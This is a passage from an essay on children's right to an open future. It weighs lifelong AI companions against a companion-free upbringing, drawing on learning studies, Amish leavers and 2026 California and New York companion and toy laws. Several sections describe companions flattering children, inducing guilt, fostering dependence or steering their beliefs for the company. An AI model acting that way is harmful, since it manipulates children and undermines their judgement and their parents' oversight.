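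The exclusion of minors is a real gain, and it may be partly due to the attorneys general, who had asked for children's conversations to be kept out of any sale. But the announcement refers to accounts of under-18 users, which seems to mean users who are under 18 now, while the attorneys general had objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors. Under the narrower wording, someone who confided in a chatbot at fifteen and has since turned eighteen gets no protection. If Nora's provider went bankrupt a month after her eighteenth birthday, a similar exclusion would not protect her, although almost everything in her record would date from her childhood.

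This loss is the hardest of the five to reverse, because nobody can make a stranger forget what they have read. Deleting the record may not be enough either. Jones argues that Character.AI may have built its models with data it had no right to collect, and asks the court to investigate this before allowing the models to be sold.

Even so, the record by itself probably doesn't narrow Nora's future below the threshold. She can still study, marry and move abroad if a company has a record of her childhood, unless an employer or a blackmailer gets hold of it. But as with bodily integrity, Nora has a claim to privacy as a child, whatever options she has later. Better design would also remove most of the problem. The rabbit could store its memory on a device in the house, keep short notes instead of whole conversations, and delete old notes unless the family chose to keep them.

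### Dependence on a provider

The description of Nora assumed that her companion's maker would still be in business when she turned eighteen. Few parents could count on that. Character.AI was founded in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy five years later. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had already stopped users under eighteen from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. It did so for safety, perhaps rightly, but one Reddit user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health and that they had lost it because they were still a minor.

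An update can have a similar effect to a closure. Users described one update as an unwanted breakup and asked for the familiar character back, with its own wording and emojis. In a survey reported by De Freitas, adult Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. Most of those adults had known their companions for a far smaller part of their lives than Nora would have known hers.

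Children recover from losing grandparents and dogs, so grief over a lost companion wouldn't by itself narrow Nora's future. The danger is that she might be unable to calm herself or make a decision without the companion, which would give whoever ran the service power over her. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. Huntington notes that family law often intervenes to correct an imbalance of power in a relationship, and argues that the law should do the same between companies and users. Nora could learn to manage without the companion, probably over some difficult months, but she couldn't get the old one back. One user who could recreate a character on another service said it wouldn't feel the same.

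Companies could give long notice of changes and let users take their records elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend this portability, along with help for people who want to leave. But portability conflicts with privacy. If Nora's record follows her from one provider to the next, she keeps something close to the same companion, but more companies will have held her secrets. The Character.AI sale involves the same conflict. Adult users keep their companions because their chats go to the buyer, while minors' chats are withheld from the buyer and minors lose whatever they had on the platform. A companion that ran entirely on the family's own equipment would largely avoid both problems, though somebody would have to maintain it for sixteen years.

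### What a companion might open up

A lifelong companion can't be wrong simply because it shapes a child who hasn't consented, since families do that too. A girl doesn't choose her older brother, but if he loves football she may spend her childhood playing in goal, and she will pick up his jokes and perhaps his fear of spiders. Her parents choose her language, her diet and the stories she hears, and many parents take their children to a church that teaches them what to think about death. Clayton objects to the religious upbringing, but even he doesn't object to a brother's influence.

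Parents and brothers love the child, while a company wants her subscription. That is a good reason to trust the company less, but it doesn't show that the company narrows her future. A strict sect that loves its children may narrow their lives far more than an AI companion that teaches them chess. Critics who judge companions by their effect on a child's options should judge the sect the same way.

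For some children, a companion might widen those options. The boy in the mountain valley could use the national language every day with a companion long before he met anyone else who spoke it. Huntington expects AI companions to help language learners and neurodivergent pupils in particular, and Knox and colleagues cite autistic teenagers' use of simple voice assistants. A disabled boy whose carers change every few months might benefit from a companion's long memory, if the companion could tell each new carer what he means by a certain gesture.

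A companion might also help a child discover ways of life her parents would not have chosen, a freedom the right to an open future expressly protects. One Reddit user tried different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and concluded that their assigned gender didn't fit. Others used invented scenes to approach painful experiences they couldn't yet describe directly. A teenager in a home where such subjects are forbidden may have nobody else to talk to.

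A child whose father hits him may be in the same position, and a companion could tell him that this is wrong and whom to call. It could also make things worse if his father controls the account and can read what he said, or if it comforts him so well that he never tells an adult and the beatings continue. The companion is useful to him mainly as a way to reach a person who can protect him.

Most of these benefits don't require a lifelong companion. The boy in the valley needs a conversation partner for some years, and the teenager needs a confidant until she can leave home or find a friend. Only a few children, like the disabled boy with changing carers, have a clear use for a companion whose memory goes back to their infancy. So the benefits are a stronger reason to give some children companions than to raise children with lifelong ones.

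Defenders can also say that early attachment to a toy is ordinary, and that nobody thinks a girl has a narrower future because she loved a stuffed rabbit at four. This is a good defence of Nora's rabbit when she is four, but it weakens as she grows up. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that AI companions combine three things that earlier toys and stories offered only in part: replies to what the user has just said, a shared past, and the impression that somebody is there. Children also normally outgrow their toys, but Nora never has to outgrow her companion, because it moves from the rabbit to the tablet to the phone. Parents who accept the defence could let her have a talking rabbit and retire it when she starts school.

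### If Nora is glad of it

Suppose Nora says at twenty-five that the companion was one of the best things in her childhood. Her parents may feel that this settles the matter, since the right to an open future exists for the sake of the adult she has become, and she has no complaint.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that a person can reasonably be glad of a choice that was a mistake. A woman who had a baby at fifteen may love her son so much that she can't wish she had waited, because then he would not exist. She is right to be glad, but it doesn't follow that having him at fifteen was a good decision. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they think of how glad they are that their own children exist.

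Nora is in a similar position. She is attached to the companion and to the person she became with it, so she would probably be glad of it whether or not it was a good idea. If her parents had never bought the rabbit, she would probably be glad of that instead, and might find the thought of a childhood with a machine rather sad. Because she would probably endorse whichever upbringing she got, her endorsement gives us little reason to prefer one over the other.

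A company that had steered her beliefs through the companion for sixteen years could also have steered her opinion of the company. But that alone isn't enough to dismiss her view. Every upbringing shapes the judgement people later use to assess it, so we would also have to dismiss the views of Felix and everyone who is grateful for a religious childhood.

It makes more sense to ask how Nora reached her view. Her endorsement of her companion would carry some weight if she knew people who grew up without one, had heard the best criticisms, understood how the company made its money, and had gone a year without it. It would carry much less if she had never gone a week without it and became distressed when anyone questioned it. A considered endorsement would be evidence that she can examine her own aims, the capacity her parents owed her.

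Even if Nora is glad she had the companion, someone may still have wronged her. Parents who read their daughter's diary were wrong to do so even if she later forgives them. Likewise, if the company sold Nora's childhood conversations, her fondness for the companion doesn't excuse the sale. Regret wouldn't prove that she was wronged, either. At twenty-five she might be embarrassed by the companion because her friends find such things childish, and that wouldn't mean her parents had closed off anything important.

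### Verdicts under the two readings

If the maximising reading bans closing any option, a companion upbringing violates Nora's right, because it rules out at least a childhood that no company recorded. But the same ban would stop her parents from moving house. If the reading instead requires parents to provide as many options as they can, it seems to favour the companion, which could teach her Portuguese and chess and let her rehearse a difficult talk with a friend. The maximising reading can therefore support both forbidding the rabbit and requiring it, which is one more reason to doubt that reading.

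The answer is clearer on the threshold reading. Nora will probably suffer some loss, and with current products she will almost certainly lose some control over what strangers know about her. But the argument fails at the premise that what remains is inadequate. She has parents who talk with her, children to quarrel with and a school that teaches her to question what she hears, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a companion that works as promised would undo all of that. The premise that better design can't prevent the losses is also false for most of them. A companion can be built without the guilt and the flattery, and its memory can be stored at home. Its companionship would still lack real needs and real stakes, but that matters only to a child who gets too little human companionship.

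Growing up with a lifelong AI companion would violate a child's right to an open future only in some cases. Parents would violate it if they let a companion replace nearly all human company, so that their daughter reached eighteen unable to form a friendship. A company would violate it by training a companion to stop her from thinking critically about what it told her, or by making her so dependent on the companion that she couldn't leave.

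Parents can see whether their daughter has friends, so they can guard against isolation much better than against steering. In 2026 no parent can check how years of conversation with a particular product would affect a child's judgement, and the company can change the product after they buy it. For Nora's parents, the risk of steering is a better reason to hesitate over the rabbit than the fear that she will love it too much.

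## Does growing up without AI companions narrow a child's future?

Felix's parents are taking a risk too. He can get an AI companion at eighteen, but he can't get a childhood with one. If companions help his classmates become better students, more skilled workers or closer friends, he may say later that his parents closed off options he needed. In steps, his complaint would go like this:

1. By the time Felix is an adult, people will need AI to learn, to work and to keep friends.
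2. Without an AI companion, a child will miss skills or friendships that he needs for this.
3. Someone who starts at eighteen can't catch up with reasonable effort.
4. So Felix will reach adulthood without an adequate capacity to run his own life, or without an adequate range of ways to live.
5. Nothing he gains by going without a companion justifies the loss.

The first premise may well come true, at least for work. The second is much weaker, because AI companions are only one kind of AI.

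### Companions and other AI

Felix's parents forbid only AI that he would talk to as a friend. Besides the school's mathematics program, he could use a chatbot at twelve to learn about photosynthesis or get help writing a computer game. This would teach him what AI does well and where it goes wrong. Most of the reasons people give for letting children use AI support giving Felix tools like these, but not a companion such as a talking rabbit.

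In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that banning chatbots for all minors would cut children off from useful tools. This is a good objection to a childhood without any AI, but it hardly applies to one without AI companions, as long as parents can separate companions from other AI tools.

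Keeping homework help and companionship apart may be hard, because a homework helper can turn into a companion. Parents who wanted to be certain would have to ban both, so a rule against companions would also deprive Felix of useful help. It would probably be better to let him use chatbots at the kitchen table for particular tasks, with the memory switched off. He would still have a few friendly chats, but they wouldn't add up to a relationship.

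After Babel asks whether we would send our children to play with intelligent aliens as soon as they landed. Most parents would keep small children at a distance. They would also want older children to learn as much as possible about the aliens, and would think badly of a school that never mentioned them.

### Learning with a chatbot

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues ran a randomised trial for the World Bank in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). Pupils of about fifteen could sign up for an after-school English course, and a lottery decided who got a place. Over six weeks in 2024, the winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor, then walked round the room to keep them on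 task.

On the final test, pupils with a place on the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those without one, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. In English alone, the gain was about 0.23 standard deviations. The course also raised their scores by 0.21 on the school's regular third-term English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Pupils who were already doing well gained most, and girls gained more than boys.

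De Simone and colleagues equate the overall result of 0.31 standard deviations with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because such conversions seem to rest on a World Bank estimate that a school year in poorer countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, according to *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*. The overall result also includes questions about computers and AI, and the gain on English alone would be about one to one and a half years. Because the course came on top of normal lessons, some of the gain may be due to as much as eighteen extra hours of English with a teacher in the room.

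Another trial found that a chatbot can also leave pupils worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) reports an experiment at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised without AI, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a version that gave hints but held back the answer.

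Compared with pupils without AI, those with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems but scored 17 per cent worse on a test they took alone, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Those with the hints solved 127 per cent more and did no better or worse on the test. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The pupils may not have noticed, since those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researcher's university.

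The two trials used chatbots differently, which helps reconcile their results. In Turkey, the chatbot took over part of the practice that every pupil was doing anyway, while the Nigerian pupils used theirs in additional lessons.

Research from 2026 hasn't settled this question. The education think tank FutureEd reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June working paper, and on the worry that pupils are skipping the mental effort in writing and science as well as mathematics. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, is more hopeful. It found that AI could help students manage their own learning if it refused to give answers and asked about their methods instead.

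All these programs were tutors or study aids, which Felix's parents can allow. If they refused him a course like the one in Benin City, he would have some reason to complain. But a pupil who does his mathematics homework without a chatbot may do better than one whose chatbot gives him the answers. If Nora's companion has helped her with every difficult sum since she was five, Felix may be ahead of her in mathematics.

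### AI at work

In August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. If daily use kept growing by six percentage points a year, nearly everyone would use AI daily by about 2040, shortly before a child who is now two turns eighteen. Growth is seldom that steady, but Felix's parents should probably assume that he will need AI in most jobs.

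The need to use AI at work currently varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44 per cent of employees in technology used AI every day, compared with 29 per cent in finance, 24 per cent in professional services and no more than 17 per cent in any other industry. A link between AI use and good jobs also does not prove that using AI leads to good jobs. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, a report on another Gallup survey, notes that employees who use AI were more likely to have good jobs already.

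A survey of about 20,000 American workers in summer 2026 gives no sign that people must start using AI in childhood to benefit from it at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of workers aged 25 to 44 said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Everyone in the older group was at least 21 when ChatGPT came out, so they all learned to use it as adults, while many of the younger workers could have used it at school. The comparison isn't quite fair, because younger people tend to have junior jobs with less scope for AI.

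Training at work may help too. Of the AI users whose employers had formally trained them, 83 per cent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Employers who offer training may also have the work best suited to AI, so the training probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

None of these surveys covered AI companions. An adult who uses AI at work has to describe a task clearly and notice when the result is wrong, and a child could learn both skills without an AI companion. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users report spending less time on searching and writing. Felix can practise those tasks with the tools he already has.

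### Starting at eighteen

The third premise would be true if learning to use AI were like learning a first language. Language learning seems to have a sensitive period, as Kuhl's Mandarin experiment suggested. Adults can still learn a new language, but most keep an accent, and a child who learns no language in the early years may never fully recover. By contrast, millions of office workers first used a computer in their thirties or forties, and many became very good at it.

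AI seems much closer to computing. Felix can already speak and write, and he would use the same sentences with a chatbot as with a person. Skill with chatbots also goes out of date, unlike skill in a language. A six-year-old who learns the quirks of a 2026 chatbot will have little use for them in 2042, when Nora will have to learn the new systems too.

The Nigerian trial offers some evidence about late starters. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that many of the pupils had never used a computer. After six weeks, those on the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on questions about AI. But the others were beginners too, so the trial doesn't show how the pupils would compare with people who had used AI since infancy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that students' gains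 did not depend significantly on how long they used AI. That is mildly reassuring, but a university course is much shorter than a childhood.

Starting early might even teach children bad habits. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* warns that primary pupils may be especially likely to accept a chatbot's output without question, because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. If Felix first uses chatbots seriously at twelve, he may find it easier to doubt them.

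But Felix could never catch up on the sixteen years of her life that Nora's companion has recorded, because his would start with no record of him. Perhaps hers could give better advice because its record includes how she coped with changing schools at seven. Felix could tell his new companion about his childhood, but only the parts he remembers. Nobody knows how useful such a record would be. Adults have always run their lives without one, so lacking one can hardly leave him below the threshold by itself.

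### When everyone else has one

Felix's friendships depend on other families' choices as well as his own parents'. Suppose his class has 25 children, and at each break he joins three of the others at random. If all three have AI companions, they play a game that requires one, and he has to sit out. If at least one has no companion, all four play football.

When 12 of his 24 classmates have companions, the chance that he sits out is 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22, or about 11 per cent. The same calculation for other numbers gives this table:

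| Classmates with a companion | Breaks Felix sits out |
|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 1% |
| 12 of 24 | 11% |
| 18 of 24 | 40% |
| 24 of 24 | 100% |

The harm to Felix grows slowly at first and then very fast as more families buy companions. The last six families to buy one do him more harm than the first eighteen combined. But if just one other family also refused, and the two children always joined the same group, Felix would never sit out.

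Real children don't choose playmates at random, and a kind friend might suggest football anyway. Nobody has measured what happens to children without AI companions in a class where most have them. At work, though, pressure seems to rise with the number of people using AI. Lazer and colleagues found that 66 per cent of workers whose coworkers nearly all used AI said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25 per cent of workers with only a few coworkers who used it.

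In 2026 Felix would lose very little, since few of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey used a companion as a friend. But each family that buys one makes it harder for the rest to refuse, so all of them could end up buying companions even if each would have preferred a class without any. Felix's parents can, for example, agree with two or three other families to wait. If nobody will join them, and at thirteen he spends most breaks alone, the complaint becomes serious, because an upbringing that leaves him without friends has the same fault with or without a companion.

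### People who leave the Amish

The Old Order Amish are the closest thing to a natural experiment in parents keeping children away from technology and schooling that their neighbours rely on. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish in North America and that at least 85 per cent of their children join the church as young adults.

Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied the 1993 directory of one settlement in north-east Ohio. About 30 per cent of the people born there between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, but only 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967 had. Over part of that time, the men had moved from farms to factories and building sites, where many met outsiders every day. So more contact with outsiders did not lead more people to leave.

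The *Yoder* judgment can't explain the whole decline, because the rate of leaving had already fallen by more than half before 1972, when the people in the youngest group began to turn fourteen. Some of that group may also have left after 1993.

Young people may stay because they like the life or because leaving is too hard, so a high rate of staying doesn't prove that they had a real choice. Those who leave before baptism see less of their families, and the church shuns those who leave afterwards. Kathryn Foster (2016), in *You Can’t Change What You Were*, an undergraduate thesis based on interviews with former Amish, notes that over 90 per cent stay in the more conservative groups, which may be partly because those groups shun people more harshly. *Religious prohibition and sacrifice* (2020) interprets the refusal of high school as a sacrifice that benefits the group's members, but a restriction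 that helps a community can also make it harder for any one person to leave.

In *Yoder Revisited* (2011), which argues for overturning the *Yoder* judgment, Raley estimates that tens of thousands of people from Amish and similar communities have gone without high school because of it. Those who leave these communities often need a high-school equivalency certificate before they can apply for ordinary jobs, as one woman explained in WYSU's *Women leaving the Amish community find support from nonprofit organizations* (2023). Some go much further, like the woman in Amish America's *Emma Miller on the Amish Descendant Scholarship Fund*, who got her certificate after she turned eighteen and eventually took a degree in economics. It took her "many years", and she says it is very hard without parents' support.

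For another undergraduate thesis, *Plain Transitions*, Leavy (2020) interviewed 15 people who had left Amish and conservative Mennonite communities. Many were lonely, and some no longer knew who they were. One man, James, had no "file folders" in his head for people who might take advantage of him. He trusted the wrong people and became homeless.

Others look back on their upbringing with affection. Peaceful Societies describes a 2006 survey in which former Amish people with higher education were mostly positive about their heritage, though people who have done well may view their past more kindly. Researchers can't say how typical these stories are. According to Amish America's *Why do Amish people leave their communities?*, very little was known about the education and work of people who leave.

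Felix's situation is only partly like that of Amish children. He finishes school, uses computers and lives among all kinds of people, and his parents won't shun him if he buys a companion when he turns eighteen. If Emma Miller could make up for missing high school, he should need far less time to make up for not having a companion. But Felix is worse off in another respect, because he may be the only child in his class without one, while Amish children grow up among others who live as they do.

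James's story suggests that if Felix has never talked to a companion before he is eighteen, he may not notice when one flatters him or tries to keep him from leaving. Foster found that people from more liberal Amish groups typically had an easier transition. They may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that some earlier contact helps. Felix's parents could show him how companions work and stay in the room while he questions a friend's companion.

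### What Felix has left

If his parents do this, the fourth premise fails. Felix can study, work, make friends, and examine his own aims at least as well as most adults do today. The only thing he lacks at eighteen that would take years to acquire is a record, and he can live without it. He has missed some of his classmates' games and jokes, but children miss things in every family.

Felix's parents would violate his right to an open future if they kept him from all AI when nearly every job required it and nobody else taught him to use it. They would also violate it if they held to the rule while it left him friendless. Some children need an AI companion more than Felix does. Without one, the disabled boy whose carers keep changing could lack adequate means to act on his own aims.

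The fifth premise matters less once the fourth has failed, but Felix does benefit from not having an AI companion. No company holds a record of his childhood, and he may get more practice with people if he spends the time with them. After Babel cites a study in which people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they had few friends offline. But that may be because unhappy people seek out companions more often, so Felix's parents shouldn't count on him being happier without one.

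### Changing course at two, eight and fifteen

Parents can change their minds about AI companions, and how much the child loses when they do depends on her age. Nobody has studied this for lifelong companions, so the comparison below is a judgement based on evidence about toys, screens and older users.

| Age | Nora's parents take the companion away | Felix's parents give him one |
|---|---|---|
| Infancy | She soon forgets it, but can't get back the talk with her parents that it replaced | He has missed nothing he will need |
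| Primary school | She may grieve as she would for a pet, and then turn to other children | He learns to use it quickly, but has missed some shared games |
| Adolescence | She may lose her main confidant and need months of help | He can start at once, but can't recover friendships he lost by being left out |

In infancy, waiting is the easier choice to reverse. If Felix's parents decide on his third birthday that they were wrong, they can buy him a rabbit the same afternoon. Nora's parents can take hers away, but they can't be sure that the company will delete what it recorded, and she will have passed through part of the period when her speech depends most on talk with adults.

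At eight, the difference is smaller. Nora would probably get over the loss if her parents warned her and filled the hours with something she liked. Felix could learn the controls in a weekend, though he might feel awkward among children who had long shared jokes with their companions.

By fifteen, neither choice is easy to undo. Nora may depend on a companion she has confided in for thirteen years, and her parents would do better to help her cut down than to cancel the account overnight. Felix can still start whenever his parents agree, but he can't relive the years when his friends made their plans through their companions. His own wishes count for much more than they did when he was two. His parents could let him try a companion for a month at sixteen, provided they all talk about it afterwards and he can delete the record. That would end his strictly companion-free upbringing two years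 early, but he would have some experience to go on when the decision became his.

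## What may the state forbid companies and parents to give children?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed thirteen laws on children and technology on 10 September 2026, as Wiener (2026) reports in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*. One bans the sale of AI toys, such as talking rabbits, from 1 January 2027, and another regulates AI companions. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on companions on 28 October and one on toys on 24 November. All four laws apply to companies. A parent who lets a child talk to a companion breaks none of them, though the product may no longer be for sale or may no longer behave like a friend.

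### California: limits that parents can change

California's law on companions is called Adam's Law, apparently after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says he killed himself because of his conversations with ChatGPT. The text, reprinted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy as *SB 1119* (2026), covers any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use such a system must turn off its memory of past conversations and its push notifications by default. A child may use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child with companions from two companies could use them for four hours a day.

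Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Nora's parents could switch the memory on and lift the time limits. Felix's parents could block his access altogether, but the law guarantees them that control only until he is sixteen. The same law doesn't make companies ask a parent before a child opens an account, although federal privacy law in effect requires this for children under thirteen.

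Parents can't waive the other duties. The company must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or telling her to hide her use of it. So even if Nora's parents turned the memory on, the companion should not tell her that nobody else understands her so well. Companies also must not sell what they learn about a child from the conversations.

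If a company believes that a child is about to attempt suicide or harm themselves, it must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the alert. This restriction helps a boy whose father hits him only if the company knows about the violence.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess the risks to children and reduce them. Independent auditors must check its compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that would presumably have covered Character.AI. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual harm.

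At the signing, Newsom said parents "can't compete with the engineering". The law nevertheless puts parents in charge of its strictest limits, and a tired father may give in when his daughter begs for a third hour. But the limits apply by default, so they will protect many children whose parents never open the settings.

### New York: features that parents can't switch back on

New York's companion law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to under-18s. Four concern dangers that hardly anyone would defend: sexual content, encouragement of things like self-harm or drug use, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of safety. According to the text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the other eight are:

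- suggesting that the companion is human, is alive or has human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery
- raising the user's emotions without being asked
- using health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
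- deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings
- any other feature that simulates companionship and that the attorney general adds by regulation

New York allows children to have chatbots, but its rule about earlier sessions is almost enough by itself to prevent a lifelong companion. If Nora told her companion on Monday that her grandmother had died, it could not use this on Tuesday.

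The law has no exception for parents who consent, and it voids any contract term that waives a company's liability. Its duties only make sense for a company, although its definition of an operator includes any person who "provides" a companion to a user, which taken literally might cover a father who lends his phone. Nora's father could probably prove his own age, open an account and hand her the phone. The company would have checked the account holder and might never know that a child was using the account.

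In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that says "I like how you set that out" might be giving an opinion, flattering the pupil, or both. A history program in which children interview Cleopatra could also be unlawful, because it presents itself as a human character.

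The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, complained that the bill would cover homework help, language learning and tools for disabled people. The final law still covers nearly any system that holds a conversation, and exempts research and technical assistance only if the program can't respond on other topics. The Council exaggerated if it meant that children would lose such tools, because companies can keep offering them without the twelve features. It has a stronger case about memory, because New York makes no exception for the disabled boy whose carers keep changing, while in California his parents could switch the memory on.

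### Which state banned AI toys first?

California enacted its ban on AI chatbot toys before New York did, although New York's legislature voted first. New York's lawmakers approved their ban in June 2026, as Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports, but Governor Hochul did not sign it until November. California's legislature approved SB 867 by large majorities at the end of August, and Governor Newsom signed it ten days later. California's ban also takes effect first, on 1 January 2027, followed by New York's on 22 February, according to the Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

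The California law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy containing a companion chatbot, or to possess one with intent to sell it. It covers toys for children under sixteen and expires on 1 January 2031. New York's law lasts five years and covers toys for children aged twelve and under. It applies to online and physical shops (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026).

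But it's unclear whether New York State Assembly's *A. 11144--B* (2026) lets the attorney general sue shops. It forbids everyone to sell the toys, yet it lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", defined as someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. Amazon might argue that it sells the rabbit while another company provides the companion. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that anybody was hurt.

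Neither toy law makes an exception for parents who want such a toy, but neither forbids owning one. Nora's parents could keep a rabbit they already had, or buy one on a trip to another state. If they lived in New York, the state's companion law would still apply to the company that ran the rabbit, so the company could not let the rabbit call itself Nora's friend. The toy laws apply only to physical toys. The same character on a tablet comes under the companion laws, and in California it would be legal with settings chosen by a parent.

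### Congress, the European Union and Australia

States have acted partly because federal officials have little power here. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) explains that the federal product safety regulator considers psychological and emotional harm outside its authority. The regulator can recall a toy bear whose eyes come off and choke a baby, but not one that makes a child feel guilty for going to bed. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten other states with new laws on companions or similar AI by early summer, including Colorado, Georgia and Idaho.

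Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill would require companies to check ages and keep all minors away from AI companions, whatever their parents wanted. A federal bill on AI toys followed. But Levy reported at the end of October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump had warned states against doing so.

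Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. While a New York company can simply remove the listed features, a European regulator has to show a harmful effect, which is difficult without long-term studies. However, the European rule is harder to evade by inventing a feature that no lawmaker thought of.

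Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, but neither they nor the child faces a penalty if the child gets an account anyway. The rule doesn't cover AI companions as such, though separate industry codes require chatbot providers to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors.

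| Law or bill | Children covered | Binds | Can a parent override it? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, companions | Under 18 | Companies | Memory, notifications and time limits only | Mostly from July 2027 |
| New York, companions | Under 18 | Companies | No | From January 2027 |
| California, toys | Under 16 | Makers and sellers | No | January 2027 to January 2031 |
| New York, toys | 12 and under | Makers and sellers | No | February 2027 to February 2032 |
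| GUARD Act, as introduced | Under 18 | Companies | No | Bill only |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting age | All | Companies and other professional users | No | Since February 2025 |
| Australia, social media accounts | Under 16 | Platforms | No | Since December 2025 |

### Do bans buy time to learn?

Both toy laws are moratoria, temporary bans meant to allow time for evidence or rules. Steve Padilla, who wrote California's, says it "hits the pause button" so that the state can get its protections right (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*). Parents expect a toy on the shelf to be safe, and no standard yet exists for a toy that talks. The paediatricians' academy in California supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Joe Frost of the British charity Alliance4Children says that children must never be "the testing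 ground" for such technology (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*).

The argument for a temporary ban on AI toys is strongest for very small children. In product tests, some of these toys told researchers where to find matches, and a three-year-old can't judge such an answer. She also loses little by playing with an ordinary teddy bear for a few years. A ban would keep her from growing up with a bad AI toy, which can't be undone later, and companies could still sell the toys in 2031 if they turn out to be good for children.

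Hinduja replies that a ban removes the conditions needed to study the toys and treats careful and careless makers alike. The Toy Association, the industry's trade body, opposes moratoria, supports study instead, and says it is writing safety guidelines. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), a comment from a libertarian think tank, adds that California's ban applies whatever safety measures a company takes. Ambrose's objection for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), that bans cut children off from useful tools, is weaker against the toy bans because children can still use a chatbot on a tablet.

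Hinduja is only partly right about research. Scientists can still study AI toys in other states and countries, as the Cambridge team did in London. The bans might even help, because researchers could compare children in the two large states that ban the toys with children in neighbouring states that allow them. Gentzkow and Shapiro used a similar accidental difference to study television. But the comparison works only if many families buy the toys where they are legal. If one child in twenty had an AI toy there, and it lowered that child's language score by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to notice. Researchers would learn much more from a randomised trial, but New York's ban on distributing the toys could make one difficult there.

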